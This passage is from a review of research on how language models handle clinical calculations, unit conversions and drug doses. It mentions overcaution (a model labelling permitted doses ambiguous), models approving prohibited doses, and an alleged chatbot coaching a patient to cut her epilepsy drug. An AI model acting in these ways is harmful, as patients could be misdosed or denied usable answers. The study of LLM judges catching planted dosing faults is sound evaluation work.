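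Supplying missing knowledge probably explains most of the improvement, but not all of it. Several calculators have more than one valid version, and Krohn-Grimberghe lists conflicts between versions as a common cause of errors in the original test. A specification identifies the version used in the answer key. A model that could already apply both versions, but had used the one not in the key, would improve without new medical knowledge.

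GPT-5.2-Thinking, which could also search the web and use tools, solved 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong. From this Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that the best achievable score is between 94.7% and 97.4%:

- **Lower figure:** 902 questions solved by GLM-4.6V, plus the 140, out of 1,100.
- **Upper figure:** the same, plus 19 questions with apparent faults in the answer key or marking and 10 ambiguous ones.

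Both figures assume that GPT-5.2-Thinking would also solve all 902 questions that GLM-4.6V got right. Krohn-Grimberghe calls this assumption reasonable because GPT-5.2-Thinking is the stronger model, but he didn't test it. If GPT-5.2-Thinking failed 5% of those questions, the lower figure would fall to 90.6%. Even a single model can lose correct answers when given more help. GLM-4.7 solved 235 of 275 questions with the specification, but 231 when it also had the extra instructions.

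The experiment is a weaker test of unit handling than it could have been, because Krohn-Grimberghe forgot to include guidance on unit conversion. He admits this in a footnote and says he noticed only when he looked at GPT-5.2-Thinking's wrong answers. The prompt did tell the models to extract values in the calculator's units, but they apparently had to supply conversion factors such as 88.4 from memory. Some of the remaining errors might have disappeared if the specification had listed these factors.

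He also divides the benchmark's difficulty into about 30 points for recalling formulas, 5 to 13 for arithmetic and 3 to 5 for extracting values. The arithmetic estimate is the least secure because it comes from the gap between the GLM models and GPT-5.2-Thinking, and these models could also differ in how well they read notes. One of his examples is a reading error that neither a formula nor code would fix. A man's creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit and 2.0 mg/dL when he came to the emergency department six days later. The question required the later value, but GLM-4.7 used the earlier one, which doubles the man's estimated clearance.

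### Ready-made calculators and generated programs

A ready-made calculator supplies both the formula and the arithmetic. Goodell, Chu and colleagues tested such tools in *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (2025). According to the review article *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, the tools reduced wrong answers from 88% to 16% for Llama-based systems and from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based ones. They also worked better than retrieval or code execution alone. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues cite a lower error rate without tools from the Goodell paper, about a third for ChatGPT across 48 tasks, presumably from a separate test.

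The result shows that most of the errors were avoidable, but not whether they came from gaps in knowledge or mistakes in arithmetic. If the calculators were correct, the remaining 4.8% must come from choosing the wrong calculator, entering wrong values or misreporting the output.

*MeNTi* (2024), another system built around medical calculators, does not allow the model to convert units itself. The model compares the unit of each value with the unit the calculator requires. If they differ, it sends the value and both unit names to a conversion tool. The model no longer has to recall the conversion factor or do the division, but it must still read both units correctly and notice that they differ.

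The agent that Zhao and colleagues built made unit errors despite its unit check. When they removed all the agent's checks on extracted values, its score on cases with several calculators fell from 59.5% to 53.4%. Those checks also look for missing values, wrong data types and inconsistencies with the note, so it is unknown how much the unit check alone contributed.

*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, from October 2026, uses a language model to write new calculators, which take work to write by hand. GPT-5.5 finds the rules for a calculator online, writes a program, and corrects it after testing it on eight example cases. The system then reuses the program for every patient. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model with extra training for this task, extracts each value and its unit from the notes.

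The full system got 86.7% of the 1,100 questions right. The next table shows its accuracy when the researchers changed one part at a time.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-8B without the extra training | 83.7% |
| No list of required values and units, and no example cases | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.5 writes programs without online rules or corrections | 73.3% |
| No programs: a trained Qwen3-8B answers directly | 69.5% |

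Removing the list and examples lowered the score by 7.5 points, although the formula and arithmetic stayed in the program. Some of that loss may come from unit errors, since the list specifies which units are allowed, but the list also covers every other kind of input.

The researchers attribute 66 of the remaining errors to the programs, but only 56 answers were wrong when they gave the programs the correct values directly. So at least ten of the 66 errors occurred only with values that Qwen3-8B had extracted, even though the researchers had counted those values as correct. Perhaps some of these values matched the reference but reached the program in a different form or unit.

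One of the program errors resembles a unit error. The task was to find the dose of dexamethasone by mouth equivalent to 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone, another steroid. GPT-5.5's program checked for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because the longer name contains the shorter one, the program treated the drug as cortisone, which has a different conversion factor, and returned 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. The arithmetic was correct, but the mistake would recur for every patient taking hydrocortisone by mouth, and the eight randomly drawn test cases had not exposed it.

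In *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained small models to write a program for each question. Their method, MedCode, can be compared with training the same models to give only the answer.

| Model | Trained to write | Laboratory formulas | Physical measurements | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Answers | 19.3% | 85.0% | 33.4% |
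| Llama 3 8B | Programs | 66.3% | 92.5% | 54.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Answers | 19.3% | 91.3% | 37.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Programs | 70.6% | 99.6% | 57.9% |

The gain of about 50 points on laboratory formulas comes from more than moving the arithmetic to a computer. The training programs stated each formula in a comment and included the conversion factor whenever a value needed one, so they taught knowledge too. The answer-only models also had to calculate without writing any steps, which made their task harder.

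Ming and colleagues then trained the models to prefer correct programs over faulty versions, some of which differed by a single constant. This raised Llama's overall accuracy to 55.3% and Mistral's to 59.7%. In a manual count, the number of programs with one or two wrong values, coefficients or constants fell from 360 to 312, but the number that had missing or unnecessary steps or failed to run rose from 87 to 144. The first group would include wrong conversion factors and the second would include skipped conversions, so the training may have reduced one kind of unit error and increased the other.

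### Whether the benchmarks test memory

Krohn-Grimberghe concludes that MedCalc-Bench mainly measures how well models remember formulas and do precise arithmetic. He argues that a doctor who takes the wrong laboratory value from a patient's chart is incompetent, but not one who can't recall a complicated scoring system. He thinks the benchmark should supply the formula, let models use tools, and grade the extracted values separately from the final answer.

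The experiments mostly support him on formulas. Supplying them produced the largest gains in his own tests and in those of Ocampo Osorio and colleagues. Khandekar and colleagues, who developed the benchmark, would partly agree, since they named knowledge recall and computational accuracy as the areas that models needed to improve. But the gains were in small or mid-range models. In February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.2% with Python and apparently no supplied formulas, about the same as GLM-4.7 with supplied formulas. Memory for formulas may no longer be what limits the strongest models.

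Open-book prompting also doesn't test whether a model can choose the right calculation, which doctors have to do using clinical judgement. MedCalc-Bench questions usually say what to calculate, so finding the formula is easy. In MedRaC's library of 785 formulas, the right one was always among the top two results. When Zhao and colleagues tested MedRaC on questions that described a clinical goal instead, its score fell from 65–77% to 11–14% on cases with several calculators, and to zero on chained cases.

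Knowledge of units is harder to classify as memory. Someone who remembers the constant 72 in the Cockcroft–Gault formula, but not that it requires creatinine in mg/dL, doesn't fully know the formula and can't use it safely. On this view, a model that enters creatinine as 134 µmol/L doesn't fully understand the formula, even if it can recite it.

However, a doctor doesn't have to remember the unit either, because an online calculator prints mg/dL beside the box. The doctor still has to notice that the laboratory report uses µmol/L, or that 134 mg/dL is impossible in a living patient. Noticing the unit takes careful reading, and recognizing the impossible value takes medical knowledge that isn't in the formula. Llama 3.1 8B, the Qwen2.5 models and Zhao and colleagues' agent still made some unit errors, which suggests that supplying the formula doesn't guarantee either.

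None of these experiments reports accuracy separately for the questions that need a conversion. The matched test proposed earlier would, and it could also supply the formula with its units and let the model run code. If a model then failed only the version in µmol/L, neither a forgotten formula nor poor arithmetic could explain the difference. Adding the conversion factor, 88.4, to the prompt would show whether the model had forgotten it or had not noticed that a conversion was needed.

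## Drug doses and conversions between drugs

A prompt can supply the fixed factor for a unit conversion, such as 88.4 for creatinine or 1,000 for milligrams to micrograms. Switching a patient from one opioid (a morphine-like painkiller) to another requires an equivalence ratio, an estimate of how much of the second drug relieves pain as well as a given dose of the first. Published sources disagree on these ratios. A model that uses a bad ratio makes a conceptual error even if its arithmetic is correct, and a unit check won't catch it because both doses may be in milligrams.

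### Exact factors and clinical ratios

*Supporting clinical guidelines for opioid conversion to methadone and tapering* compares published conversion ratios for critically ill children. The ratios differ 26-fold for switching from fentanyl to methadone and 8-fold for switching from morphine to methadone. One source gives 2.5 mg of oral methadone for each milligram of intravenous fentanyl, and another gives 26 mg. The sources adjusted differently for the drugs' potency, how long each drug stays in the body, and how much of a swallowed dose reaches the blood.

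Some of the disagreement comes from the original research. According to *Support of opioid rotation using online apps*, some conversion tables are based on trials in which most participants had never taken opioids, so the tables don't account for tolerance. Methadone's potency also changes with the dose, so no single ratio can be right for it. Doctors also disagree about conversions. In *Barriers to Safe Opioid Prescribing in Al-Ahsa Hospitals*, a pharmacist describes asking three doctors to convert one patch to oral morphine and getting three different answers.

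A conversion factor can combine exact values with a clinical estimate. To convert a fentanyl patch to a daily dose of oral morphine in milligrams, American guidance is to multiply the patch's strength in micrograms per hour by 2.4, which is 24 × 100 ÷ 1,000. The 24 hours in a day and the 1,000 µg in a milligram are exact, while the 100 is an estimate of how much more potent fentanyl is than morphine. A 25 µg/h patch therefore counts as 60 mg of oral morphine a day. Krohn-Grimberghe found that MedCalc-Bench used 0.13 instead of 2.4, which gives 3.25 mg, too low by a factor of about 18.

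The steroid error described earlier also came from a wrong ratio. The program divided by 25, the figure for cortisone, instead of 20, so its answer was 20% too low. The benchmark's answer, 6.029 mg, is also slightly low, since 162.935 × 0.75 ÷ 20 gives 6.11 mg. The answer key apparently uses 0.037 for the ratio instead of 0.0375.

### Thirteen models converting opioids

Marton, Corpman and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-engineering improves clinical safety of large language models for opioid equipotency conversion*, tested thirteen commercial models on fictional cases of patients switching opioids, with each case worded four ways. They then asked the models to convert between pairs of opioids at random doses, equivalent to 5 to 120 mg of morphine a day.

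Each answer was divided by the dose expected from reference standards and checked against two accuracy bands, a tight one of 0.85 to 1.15 times the expected dose and a broad one of 0.6 to 1.7 times. If the expected dose is 60 mg, the tight band accepts 51 to 69 mg and the broad band accepts 36 to 102 mg. A tenfold error fails both. An answer based on a published conversion ratio could also fail both, because the top of the broad band is less than three times the bottom and some published ratios differ by far more than that.

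Without help, the models generally had low accuracy in the tight band. Each model repeatedly produced similar wrong ratios for a given pair of opioids, although the ratios varied widely between pairs and models. This consistency suggests that the errors come from stored knowledge, as an invented example shows. Suppose the correct ratio is 1.5, one model has stored it as 1.0, and another has stored the correct ratio but sometimes miscalculates. The figures in parentheses are the answers divided by the expected dose.

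| Dose of first drug | Expected dose of second drug | Model with the wrong ratio | Model that miscalculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mg | 30 mg | 20 mg (0.67) | 30 mg (1.00) |
| 44 mg | 66 mg | 44 mg (0.67) | 56 mg (0.85) |
| 70 mg | 105 mg | 70 mg (0.67) | 10.5 mg (0.10) |

The models' errors looked more like random slips, which would scatter the answers as the dose changed, than like a wrong conversion ratio, which would shift every answer by the same proportion.

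An error of constant proportion could have other causes. A model that always skipped the same metric conversion would also be wrong by a constant factor, but that factor would be a power of ten. A model might also reduce doses for safety, as doctors often do when starting a new opioid, because tolerance to one opioid carries over only partly to another. A model that always took off 25% would fail the tight band even if it used the correct conversion ratios. But a uniform reduction would affect every pair of drugs equally, which doesn't fit the wide variation between pairs.

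Differences in wording between the four versions accounted for 76% of the variance in answers within a scenario. If a model always used the same conversion ratio for each pair of drugs, rewording the case would change nothing. Perhaps the models had learned several ratios from conflicting sources, and the wording affected which one they used. It could also have affected whether they reduced the dose for safety. Neither is an arithmetic error, and random slips should mostly fall in the other 24%. The 76% is only a share of the variance, so rewording could have changed a typical dose by 2 mg or by 50 mg.

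Marton and colleagues then added reference tables and explanations of the units to the prompts. Accuracy improved significantly, and more than half of the models got a high proportion of morphine-equivalent conversions within the tight band. As with supplied formulas, the tables may have provided knowledge the models lacked, or they may only have shown which of several competing ratios the researchers count as right. The reported gain is for tables and unit explanations combined, so it is unknown how much came from better handling of units.

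### Doses for children and for patients with kidney failure

Once the prescriber has chosen the dose per kilogram, calculating a dose from body weight usually requires only exact conversion factors. In *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025) gave nine such calculations to 101 nurses and three models in the summer of 2024. In one, a 10 kg child needs 10 mg/kg of a painkiller from a bottle containing 1.25 g in 5 ml. The child needs 100 mg and each millilitre contains 250 mg, so the answer is 0.4 ml. Misreading 1.25 g as 1.25 mg would give 400 ml, which is 1,000 times the correct volume.

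GPT-4o and Claude got all nine questions right, the nurses averaged 93%, and Llama 3 8B got six right. (The paper calls the Claude model 3.0 in some places and 3.5 in others.) The three questions Llama missed were answered correctly by 91% to 98% of nurses, but it got the two that nurses found hardest. Levin and colleagues describe all of Llama's mistakes as "reduction errors" without defining the term, so it is unclear whether they involved units. Nine questions are too few to show that a model is safe. A model that is right 90% of the time would get a perfect score on 39% of nine-question tests.

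Harder cases require clinical judgement about the dose itself. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six free chatbots for antibiotic doses for three fictional patients with kidney failure, two of them children on continuous dialysis. Six investigators entered the prompts between July and September 2025 and compared the answers with doses they had agreed on from the literature. Each investigator also gave one chatbot the same prompts three times. In the last column, 100% means the highest daily dose was twice the lowest.

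| Chatbot | Agreement with the literature | Answers using equations for drug levels | Average variation between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94% | 0 of 18 | 50% |
| Claude | 69% | 10 of 18 | 108% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 69% | 6 of 18 | 126% |
| Perplexity | 69% | 0 of 18 | 263% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 50% | 15 of 18 | 469% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 11 of 18 | 248% |

ChatGPT used equations most often, and the investigators judged all of them appropriate, but half of its doses disagreed with the literature. OpenEvidence, a clinicians' chatbot trained on medical literature, used no equations and agreed with the literature most often. For these patients, finding a suitable published dose apparently mattered more than calculating one. Agreement also depended on the reference used for comparison. Claude agreed with the investigators' doses 69% of the time but with LexiComp, a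 drug reference used in hospitals, only 28% of the time.

The answers varied between repeats, unlike the stable ratios in the opioid study. This may be because converting between two opioids requires one remembered number, whereas these cases require a series of assumptions about the patient and the dialysis machine, any of which can change between repeats. This explanation is tentative because there were only three patients.

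### Tenfold errors and swapped units

In one reply to Hambrick and colleagues, Claude made both a clinical error and a tenfold conversion error. For a child weighing 10 kg, it recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day, well below the 800 to 1,200 mg supported by the literature. It then converted this to 13 to 17 mg/kg per hour, when the correct figure is 1.3 to 1.7. A nurse who followed the hourly rate would give 3,120 to 4,080 mg a day, more than two and a half times the supported maximum. Earlier in the same reply, Claude had correctly adjusted the dialysis flow for the child's body surface area, which is a harder calculation.

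Tenfold errors also occur in the strongest models, though rarely. In *MedPhysBench*, which tests radiation doses instead of drugs, the four best models of October 2026 gave 2,100 answers, of which nine were marked wrong. Three of the nine had a misplaced decimal point that made a beam's dose ten times too high or too low. All three were among the models' about 210 answers to one type of problem. The models had no access to code, and having it would probably have prevented these errors.

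*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) studied whether another model would notice such errors. Ghafouri planted faults in correct records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system. The faults included 18 potassium or magnesium doses multiplied or divided by ten, and 60 doses or recorded values that kept their number but changed unit, for example from mEq to mg. For potassium chloride, 40 mEq is about 3,000 mg, so an order for 40 mg would supply about a 75th of the intended dose.

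None of these 78 faults changed the agent's final message. Six LLM judges given only that message could not detect faults of this kind, and they flagged 56% of the correct records as unsafe. When the judges were also given the orders and the hospital system's replies, they flagged only about 7% of the correct records and detected most faults that had left the final message unchanged. The medical model MedGemma was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. The errors were planted, so the results don't show how often agents make such mistakes themselves.

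### Correct arithmetic and unsafe doses

A dose can also be unsafe because the model ignored a rule or a fact about the patient. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen. GPT-4o mini approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because the total stays within a daily maximum of 4,000 mg. The daily total is correct, but each dose is twice the 1,000 mg allowed at one time.

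The models approved between 14% and 61% of the prohibited doses. GPT-5.6-terra, the newest, gave the same answer in 94% of repeated runs but was right on only 55% of questions, so consistency did not indicate accuracy, as in the opioid study. It approved 15% of prohibited doses and more often labeled them ambiguous, so many of its errors were overly cautious. Supplying the drug labels improved accuracy but made models more likely to overlook missing information, such as the time of the last dose.

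Putting rules in the prompt helped only partly with potassium, which can stop the heart if the dose is too high. In *Don't stop the heart*, GPT-5-Chat answered questions about 20 cases three times each. Adding a dosing guideline to the prompt reduced its errors from 165 to 104 and raised its accuracy from 45% to 65%. The model expressed high confidence every time. Dosing remained among the areas with the most errors, but the published counts don't separate miscalculated doses from poorly chosen ones. The answer key is also debatable, since the clinicians surveyed agreed with the recommended treatment in only 67% of cases.

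Other failures involve no calculation. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) includes an example report in which Claude Opus 4.7 recommended "standard dosing" of amoxicillin for a child weighing 17 kg. A safe answer would have specified 80 to 90 mg/kg a day, or 1,360 to 1,530 mg a day for this child.

Questions about insulin often leave out an earlier dose. Rapid-acting insulin works for several hours, so a second dose can add to the first and lower blood sugar dangerously. *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia* (Healey, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions from imaginary parents of diabetic children with high blood sugar. The models often advised an immediate dose without adequately warning about insulin already given. This happened in 34% of answers from Claude Opus 5.5 and 98% from the ChatGPT website. It rarely happened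 when the question mentioned a recent dose or meal, which suggests that the models could use this information but often failed to ask for it.

### Simulated questions and harm to patients

All of these results come from test questions or simulations. In *AI in Action*, Murphy, Allshouse and colleagues (2026) came closer to practice by using the records of 60 women with diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT's first recommended dose averaged 13.3 units of insulin a day more than the clinicians had prescribed, but none of the women received ChatGPT's dose, and the difference alone doesn't prove that it was unsafe. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports Doximity's October 2026 announcement that general models make many dosing errors and that its own dose-checking tool does better. Doximity sells that tool, so its claims need similar care.

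There is no good evidence yet that a language model's arithmetic or unit error in a dose has harmed a patient. This is weak reassurance, because a hospital could easily report a wrong dose without mentioning that someone had asked a chatbot. Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, describes a lawsuit in which a family alleges that ChatGPT guided a woman in coming off her epilepsy drug before she died. The allegation concerns the advice to reduce the drug, not a miscalculated dose or a confused unit.
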